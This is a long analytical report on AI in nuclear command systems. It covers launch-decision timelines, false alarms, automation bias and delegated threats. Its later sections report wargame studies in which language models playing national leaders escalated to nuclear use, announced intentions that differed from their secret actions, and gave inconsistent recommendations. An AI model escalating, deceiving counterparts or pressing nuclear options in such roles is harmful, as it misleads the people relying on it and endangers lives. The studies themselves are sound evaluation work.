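Horowitz also said in a Texas National Security Review interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, that Russia and China have worried for decades that the United States could destroy their leadership in a first strike. If only the United States is really confident of retaliating, his claim would still be correct but no longer reassuring, because nearly every other nuclear power would have a reason to take risks.

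### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Governments feel more pressure to hurry when they believe they are in a race. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy rather than a kind of weapon. Many prefer the term "technology race". They also agree that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications.

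Others compare the rivalry to the Space Race, in which prestige drove much of the effort. The comparison matters because a public success in science or industry might satisfy a state that wants prestige but would not satisfy one that fears its missiles are vulnerable.

American politicians and executives often describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking the race it says it is already in. This is a security dilemma in Herz's sense, because if American leaders speed up in the belief that China is racing, they give Chinese leaders a new reason to start.

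However, their judgement about China concerns superintelligence and is weak evidence about military AI. China could be in no hurry to build a machine that surpasses human intelligence and still be fielding software to track American submarines as fast as it can. Stafford and colleagues count subsidies for chip factories and limits on chip exports as part of a race, but these show competition over industrial capacity, not that either country is putting untested systems into service. The narrower military competition matters most for nuclear stability, and the public knows least about it.

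### What nuclear powers have adopted

As of 2026, the public record does not show how fast any nuclear power is putting AI into its NC3. Nuclear powers have automated many parts of these systems since the 1960s, mostly with fixed rules rather than software that learns from data. The table separates what is on the public record from what Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, expects or infers.

| State | On the public record | Horowitz's judgement |
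|---|---|---|
| United States | A pledge of human control; a crewed B-21 bomber | It wants no AI in the core of NC3, but AI will arrive through shared sensors |
| Britain and France | A pledge of human control | They reject AI-enabled decisions on nuclear use |
| China | A pledge of human control | It rejects AI-enabled decisions on nuclear use, but AI will arrive through shared sensors |
| Russia | Perimeter; the announcement of Poseidon | A "wild card": fragments of evidence suggest doubts about automated launch, but its weapons suggest some interest |
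| North Korea | No reliable information | Its vulnerability makes it the most worrying case |

The pledges cover decisions to use nuclear weapons but leave most other uses of AI open. A country could keep its promise while using AI to combine radar and satellite data, filter warnings or suggest targets. Horowitz thinks some of this is bound to happen because nuclear command relies partly on the same sensors as conventional forces. Shanahan made a similar prediction in 2025. Both predictions are informed, but neither man identified a specific system in service.

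Stafford and colleagues, citing a 2020 article, wrote that the United States, Russia and China seemed to be moving towards greater automation, including systems that recommend options for retaliation. In 2019, two American writers proposed that the United States consider a fully automated system to detect an attack and respond. The American government has since committed itself to human control. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* called for independent review, audit logs and tests with human operators before governments use AI in "nuclear-adjacent systems". The recommendation isn't evidence of how many such systems are already in use.

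A government that had put AI into its warning network would have good reasons to hide it, so we can't tell from the lack of public evidence whether adoption is slow or secret.

### The case that armed forces are cautious

Horowitz thinks armed forces are unlikely to accept unreliable equipment, because "militaries want their systems to work." Many warnings about hasty deployment assume that they will accept it. Modern forces test equipment before they field it, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical tasks has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the United States. Leaders also like to control escalation, and a machine that could launch nuclear weapons would take that control away. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he said the Pentagon had been too slow to expand uses of AI that had already proved effective.

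This argument is convincing for launch decisions, where automation offers little benefit and a mistake could destroy the country that made it. It is weaker for the systems around those decisions. An algorithm that sorts satellite images may seem harmless to the officials who approve it, even if its output later reaches a nuclear commander.

Armed forces have also accepted serious risks under pressure. Stafford and colleagues note that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the armed forces moved quickly from biplanes to jets. They also describe Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that someone down the chain of command might do "something foolish", but he wanted to be able to stop an invasion even if communications failed. The accidents happened in wartime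 and Eisenhower made his decision when he feared a sudden attack, so armed forces' caution in peacetime is a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis.

It's also hard to say what would count as proof that a nuclear warning system works. Engineers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they must train an algorithm on simulated ones, and a simulation may leave out whatever makes the real event confusing. Horowitz answers that human operators train on the same simulations, and argues that it's fair to compare the algorithm with whoever was doing the job before. An algorithm that makes mistakes might still improve on a tired officer who makes more. But officers can notice that something about a warning makes no sense, while an algorithm facing a situation outside its training data may fail unpredictably.

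In the same interview, Horowitz said he might be wrong if the danger comes from many small additions of AI, each good but imperfect, whose interactions add a risk that is hard to describe, let alone measure. Suppose a warning passes through 20 components and each handles it correctly 99 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one goes wrong. Redundant sensors and human checks would catch many of these errors, but fewer if several components had learned from the same data and made the same mistake. An armed force could test every component, find each one reliable, and still not know how the whole system would behave in its first real crisis.

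## Speed of operations: decision time in a crisis

A land-based Russian missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half as long. The president's decision time is only part of that flight. It starts once officers have detected, assessed and reported the attack, and ends at the last moment when an order could still launch American missiles from their silos.

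### From detection to launch

Launch on warning is a posture of firing after detecting evidence of an incoming attack but before it lands. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) describes minute by minute how this would work. Blair had been an American missile launch officer and was a prominent critic of the posture.

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
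| 4 | Warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call senior advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
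| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president would have about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". These are outsiders' estimates of a partly secret procedure. Advisers might not add much in that time. Blair notes that some do not join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

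The same procedure would leave the president no time to deliberate if a submarine-launched missile arrived in 15 minutes. Blair's steps take ten minutes before deliberation starts and at least five between the order and the first launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, calls an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time.

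The deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos, because they cannot move. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing after 35 minutes, after Russian warheads have landed. A president who lets the deadline pass may lose these missiles but keeps the submarines at sea. Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning, but their policy has been not to rely on it.

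According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the first missile-warning radars gave commanders 15 minutes' notice, and satellites made launch on warning more practical in the early 1970s. In a 1968 history, the Strategic Air Command called launch on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines that might attack American missile fields. The option entered the official war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to documents collected by the Archive (2019). The same collection includes a 1975 RAND estimate that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Blair's figures for 2019 are similar, so decades of improvements in computers seem to have saved little time after the president decides.

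### How a faster conventional war could change launch rules

Horowitz is concerned with AI's effect on the conventional war that might precede a nuclear one. AI does not shorten a ballistic missile's flight, but armed forces want it partly so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond. A government fighting a force that uses AI this way may fear losing its command posts or leaders before it has made a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

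One response is to adopt launch on warning, so that the weapons leave before an attack can reach them, but this makes a false alarm more dangerous. The other is to delegate launch authority in advance, so that commanders can fire if they lose contact with the leadership, much as Eisenhower allowed in Europe. Delegation reduces what a rival can gain by killing the leaders, but it also gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly firing during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2 per cent.

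Hypersonic missiles could create similar pressure, but Horowitz thinks AI differs because it may both speed up a war and tempt leaders to let an algorithm replace their judgement. Chambers and colleagues point out that by the time a president has to consider a nuclear strike, conventional fighting may also have destroyed some of the warning sensors that would show whether an attack is real.

American missile-warning procedures already lower the standard of evidence when time is short. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command document. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because the missiles arrive so soon. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning, although both kinds of warning draw on the same satellites. In peacetime,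 an operator in the regional system must take two actions to release a report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one.

The document is old, and newer rules may have replaced it, but the trade-off remains. If leaders come to believe that a long-range attack could also disable them within minutes, they will have a reason to accept the regional standard for nuclear warning.

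Horowitz also gives an objection to this argument. Governments already plan for nuclear decisions under great stress, often in scenarios where a conventional war has gone badly, and even a rapid conventional defeat need not destroy their ability to retaliate. This objection is strong for a state with submarines that an enemy cannot find and several ways to send them orders, but much weaker for a state that has few weapons or sends its nuclear orders over the same networks as its conventional ones.

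### The case that faster detection buys time

Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz connects this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation. People under time pressure tend to rely on intuition, and a few extra minutes would allow more deliberation.

Blair's timetable gives a rough idea of how much time faster software could save. Nine minutes pass between the satellites' first detection and the end of the president's briefing. If software cut that to five minutes, the president would have 11 minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But people spend much of the nine minutes reporting to other people, and a better algorithm would not speed that up much. Faster software also can't make a ground radar detect a missile before the missile comes into view. Most of the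 extra time would therefore come before the radars could confirm the attack, when the president would have only satellite data to rely on.

A larger gain might come from detecting launch preparations. Chambers and colleagues recommend better intelligence on the signs of an impending attack, so that advisers could gather and prepare options hours or days earlier. AI could help find those signs. Johnson argues that such tools could give commanders more time to make informed decisions, but could also help them pre-empt an attack more rapidly. A leader who learns that a rival is preparing its missiles can use the extra hours to call the rival or to strike first.

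Several writers expect AI, on balance, to leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that AI speeds up the war around commanders, even though it may appear to give them longer to deliberate, and that subtle signals of restraint get lost. Shanahan expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits of AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. All three are reasoning about what is likely, and none offers a measurement.

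The two positions partly concern different situations. A missile's flight time does not depend on how fast either government thinks, so faster detection leaves a leader more time to decide. In a conventional campaign, the time a government has to respond depends on how soon its opponent is ready to move again. If both use AI to plan faster, each has to respond sooner and neither gains time. AI could give leaders a few more minutes to decide after a missile launch but take away days of decision time in the crisis before it.

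### The 1983 false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Horowitz believes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

Oko did not use machine learning, so the case shows the danger of automated warning in general. Horowitz fears that AI could remove the kind of check that Petrov provided. A government that fully trusted its algorithms might employ fewer watch officers or none, and any who remained might defer to the machine out of automation bias.

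It is hard to know how close the world came to war. Petrov reported to superiors and could not launch missiles himself. If he had reported an attack, they would have had less time to decide how to respond, and the first human judgement they received would have been wrong.

American warning systems have failed too. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the missile-warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip triggered another false warning of an attack. Errors can also occur after a decision. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

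Chambers and colleagues find some reassurance in the record, because officers recognized every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. But a process that missed one false alarm in ten would still have a 35 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. The superpowers were also not fighting each other in 1979, 1980 or 1983, so these cases don't show how well the checks would work during a war.

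### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

How much to trust an alarm depends on the sensor's accuracy and on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose, in an invented example, that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, a million occasions would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be right.

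In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A million occasions would then include 10,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms would now be right, although the sensor is the same.

A second sensor makes a large difference. The table is based on the assumptions that a radar is as accurate as the first sensor and that their errors are independent.

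| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the first alarm | If the radar then detects nothing | If the radar also detects an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 91 per cent | 9 per cent | More than 99.9 per cent |

The United States requires this kind of confirmation. Chambers and colleagues explain that officers treat a warning as a credible threat only when two sources using different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, agree. But in Blair's timetable the radars need 10 to 15 minutes to confirm a warning. A leader who decides in the first ten minutes of a crisis may be acting on the 91 per cent figure, when a short wait would have lowered it to 9 per cent.

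Analysts also consider the international situation when they assess a warning. This protects against false alarms in peacetime, when a surprise attack is very unlikely, but makes them more believable in a crisis. The added trust is justified only if an attack has become more likely. If leaders raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 because they have misread a rival's defensive preparations, they will trust a false alarm far more than they should.

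False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as operators relax safeguards and many conventional missiles are in flight. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an alarm would be right only half the time, even if the chance of attack were 1 in 100. A leader who still relied on the sensor's peacetime record would put the figure at 91 per cent.

How sure a leader has to be before launching depends on what a quick launch would save. Suppose launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, a harm of 100. If the alarm is real, launching avoids a harm of only 5, because the submarines could retaliate anyway. By Schelling's comparison of odds and losses, launching looks better only if the odds of a real attack are above 100 to 5, a probability of about 95 per cent. The crisis alarm, at 91 per cent, is not enough. If most of the state's weapons are in silos and launching avoids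 a harm of 50, the threshold falls to 67 per cent, and the same alarm is enough. Survivable forces therefore make it much safer to wait, even though they don't provide earlier warning.

Decision time bears on whether the United States should give up launch on warning. Kimball urges nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option because it makes a disarming attack harder for Russia to plan. They also judge that Russia could not destroy most American nuclear forces unless it became dramatically better at tracking submarines, which suggests that the option adds little deterrence for now. If AI made submarines easier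 to find, the option would deter more, but a false alarm would also be more likely to persuade a president to fire.

### Johnson's flash war

Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* opens with a fictional war between the United States and China in 2025. As Arms Control Today notes, the war lasts less than two hours, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain exactly what happened. Neither country uses fully autonomous weapons, but each has rushed an AI advisory system into service before finishing its tests. The American system supports non-lethal work such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management.

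The table follows Johnson's 2022 version. The last column, an assessment of each step, is not part of his story.

| Time | What happens | What more time or a human check could change |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel in Taiwan's waters and sinks it | Little, since the collision has already happened |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the crisis beyond Beijing's ability to contain it | Officials could expose some of the fakes |
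| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions hit American and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese nuclear launchers start to move | American officials could ask why the launchers are moving |
| 07:20–07:25 | The American system urges a show of force, and the White House approves a flight by an uncrewed bomber | A great deal, since nothing requires an answer in five minutes |
| 07:35–07:45 | The Chinese system notices heavier American military communications, predicts an attack and urges limited conventional strikes on targets including Guam | A great deal, since analysts could suggest other explanations |
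| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders approve the strikes | A great deal, if they trust their forces to survive an American attack |
| 07:55 | The American system warns of the strikes and recommends a limited nuclear attack | The president could refuse |

The best chance to stop the war comes at 07:25. No missile is in the air, and the United States would lose little by waiting until the afternoon. When China seized the American underwater glider in 2016, diplomats had days to settle the matter, and it ended peacefully.

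A check by a human analyst would also have helped at 07:35, because heavy communications are poor evidence of an attack. American commanders would talk more in any serious crisis, especially after Chinese launchers had begun to move. The advisory system treats this response to China's own actions as a sign of American intentions, and an analyst could have pointed this out.

Other steps are hard to believe. Public anger over a sunken drone would probably take longer than 20 minutes to get beyond a government's control. A bomber flying from Guam would need about three hours to reach the Taiwan Strait, so both governments would have had time to reconsider even after the White House gave the order. It is also unclear why a logistics and energy management system would be able to recommend a nuclear strike.

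The nuclear recommendation is the weakest part of the story. The Chinese attack is conventional and limited, and it doesn't threaten American submarines, so the president doesn't have to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing them. A nuclear strike would also probably arrive too late to stop an attack that China has already ordered. Johnson says that political leaders authorized the nuclear exchange, but he skips from the machine's advice to the aftermath without explaining why a president would agree.

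The middle of the story is more convincing. Each system treats the other side's reaction as a new threat, and its advice produces the next reaction. This could happen without AI, as it did in 1914, but here two machines supply the interpretation and the people in charge have five or ten minutes to question it. Johnson acknowledges in his 2023 article that arguments about nuclear escalation are mostly deductive because evidence is so scarce, and he values imagined cases for challenging assumptions. His flash war scenario can help planners decide where to put a check, but it doesn't show how likely such a war is.

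Most of the implausible timing would disappear if the same events took two days instead of 85 minutes. The bomber would have time to arrive, the public to become angry, and leaders to consult their advisers. The war could still happen if those advisers relied on the same two systems and nobody asked how the systems had reached their conclusions.

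## Human judgement and AI advice

An adviser can always ask how an AI system reached its conclusion, but whether anyone does so in a crisis depends partly on how frightened they are, how they see the rival and how much they trust machines. Tang's psychological regulators already include fear and misperception, and trust in machines belongs with them. It can ease the security dilemma if people let a good system correct their worst-case assumptions, and worsen it if they let a bad system confirm them.

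The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. Software like this can make officials' suspicions look like the result of a calculation, and a leader who treats that result as new evidence counts the same suspicions twice.

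### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means trusting a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts it with algorithm aversion, which means relying on one's own judgement despite evidence that favours the algorithm.

Suppose software sorts warnings into real attacks and false alarms and is right 95 per cent of the time. An officer reviews its answers, accepting half of the wrong ones and rejecting a tenth of the right ones. The final answer is then wrong 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12 per cent of the time, so the officer's review more than doubles the error rate.

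For a state whose submarines can retaliate later, acting on a false alarm is far worse than dismissing a real warning. An officer who wrongly rejects the software's alarms therefore does less harm than one who wrongly rejects its finding that no attack is coming.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct. They described its source either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

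Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time overall. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers. The table shows the estimated chance of a change.

| Measure of background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 per cent | 29 per cent | 22 per cent |
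| Knowledge | 22 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Experience | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 18 per cent |
| All three combined | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the figures for the highest levels are based on few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions.

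Changing an answer can also be reasonable. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one is a more useful measure. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that training might help, but the researchers measured participants' backgrounds rather than assigning them, so some other difference between participants may explain the result.

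The description of the adviser also mattered. When the adviser was described as "extensively tested", participants followed the human analyst most often, but when it was described as still in testing, they followed the algorithm more often than the analyst. People may therefore trust an unfinished AI system more than a human trainee, which is worrying if armed forces field AI early.

None of these participants faced real danger. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so a nuclear commander might be harder to persuade. But high stakes and military training do not always prevent overreliance. In 2003, the American Patriot air defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to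 an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Giving up judgement to make a threat credible

A government might also remove human judgement on purpose. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car shows the other driver that he can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader could do something similar by putting a machine in charge of carrying out a nuclear threat. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer's program will not account for that unless somebody writes it to.

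Three experiments in Britain tested the idea on 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament later that year. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning. Members of the public then read an explicit nuclear threat in which either President Putin kept control of the decision or an AI system would launch automatically. The MPs read both versions of the explicit threat.

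In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also lowered support for going ahead with missiles and strike aircraft from 54 to 45 per cent. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a machine, rather than Putin, controlled the launch. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent.

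In the first experiment, participants in the automated group were told that a computer would make the final decision. The later two experiments left this out because a real system might include an override. All three produced at least some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, but the MPs did not.

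The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In reality, a rival would struggle to confirm what launch software does, and automating a threat does not strengthen it if nobody believes it. The participants were also not asked whether Britain should attack the launch system first. An automated threat might persuade one government to back down, but it would raise another government's estimate of p and give that government a reason to destroy the system's radars and command posts.

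This motive complicates Horowitz's claim that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. Such a state has little need to automate retaliation, but it might still automate a threat to win a dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that doing so could increase the risk of nuclear use.

### Language models as leaders in a simulated crisis

Some researchers have asked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make the decisions themselves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

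On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident rule replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell this had happened.

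In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the less powerful kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one appearance accounts for about 7 percentage points.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
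|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

The last column is misleading unless the reader knows about the accident rule. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself, while Gemini deliberately chose it once.

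GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games, whereas without a deadline it crossed the threshold in only 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. Its earlier restraint led its opponents to keep predicting restraint until it struck. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made the model less likely to escalate except when it otherwise faced certain defeat, but he acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove this. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

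Threats did little to reduce escalation in the games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The design of the games helps explain this aggression. Each game had a winner, so a concession moved a player towards defeat without the benefits that peace would bring a real country. The briefing for one leader described him as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. In one game, Claude cited this warning in its recorded reasoning as a reason to press its advantage. The models may be poor at restraint, but some of them were also given briefings or scenarios that discouraged it.

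### The same question asked five times

A broader test produced far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences to some versions to raise the pressure. Each model answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

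Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. They recommended the threat or use of nuclear force between 8 per cent of the time (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM), and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

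The answers were often inconsistent. Across all eight models, the five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 per cent | 13 per cent |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 per cent | 17 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 per cent | 21 per cent |
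| Qwen3 | 37 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 per cent | 20 per cent |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 per cent | 34 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |

A leader who asks a model once would not know that a second answer might have been very different. An official who wanted a particular recommendation could also keep asking until the model gave it. A more consistent model is not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

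The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added pressure. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear doctrines differ. But a model that predicts nuclear threats from North Korea might also classify an ambiguous North Korean move as one, a possibility Jensen and colleagues did not test.

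The two studies report very different rates of nuclear use partly because they count different things. Payne's study found it in 95 per cent of games, while the other found it in under 2 per cent of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in design, since Payne's models faced an opponent who fought back and a rule that could only make their choices more violent. The two studies also used mostly different model versions.

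### What these games say about real advisers

Neither study compared its models with people who faced the same choices. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. People also sometimes use nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz describe games with officers, officials and academics in which some teams could use a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those teams launched a nuclear attack. High rates of nuclear use in a game may therefore be partly due to the lack of real casualties.

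A real advisory system would also differ from the models in these studies. An armed force would give it secret data, tailored instructions and probably extra training, any of which could make it more or less aggressive. It would usually answer narrower questions, such as where a missile unit has gone. It could also suggest options the benchmark left out, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19 per cent of escalation responses, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

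Most importantly, a person would decide whether to act on the advice. The games cannot show whether that person would accept a nuclear recommendation, and Horowitz and Kahn's experiment shows only how civilians respond to advice about aircraft. No study described here gives experienced officials a language model's advice in a simulated nuclear crisis and measures how it changes their decisions.

The games are more useful for finding faults in models than for estimating the chance of war. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next is unfit to be anyone's only adviser, even if the scenario is unrealistic. Payne's results also suggest that officials should not rely on a model until it has passed tests both with and without deadlines, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe in one set of games and reckless in the other.

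### Why leaders would keep the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that experiments like Payne's put AI in a role that no government would give it. (It says that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but Payne's figure is the share of games, not decisions.) Politicians are usually confident in their own judgement, and launching nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed to hand that decision to a machine would probably lose office. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, although a government would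 be unlikely to advertise such a project.

AI Frontiers argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war, because nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners usually choose in advance. This reasoning applies to cities and silos but much less to mobile launchers.

The political argument is persuasive for peacetime and for any leader who expects to survive long enough to decide. But leaders have given up some control when they feared losing all of it. Eisenhower delegated authority to commanders in Europe, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, although both arrangements left the launch to people.

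Self-confidence can also reduce or increase the danger. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. A confident leader may reject mistaken AI advice to attack, but may also ignore a correct AI assessment that no attack is under way. Confidence does not protect against an AI error that matches what the leader already thinks.

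### Deciding on what the machine lets through

A leader can keep full authority over a launch and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the crisis. Suppose a leader puts the chance of a first strike at 10 per cent. The day's intelligence includes three alarming reports, each twice as likely if an attack is coming, and three reassuring ones, each half as likely. These cancel out, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. But if software that searches for threats passes on only the alarming reports, a leader who reasons perfectly from them will arrive at 47 per cent, which is enough to cross a first-strike threshold of 40 per cent.

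The leader's judgement in this example is independent only if some of the evidence reaches them without going through the software. Requiring a human to approve every launch would not help. The problem differs from automation bias in the usual sense, because the software gave no advice for the leader to accept or reject.

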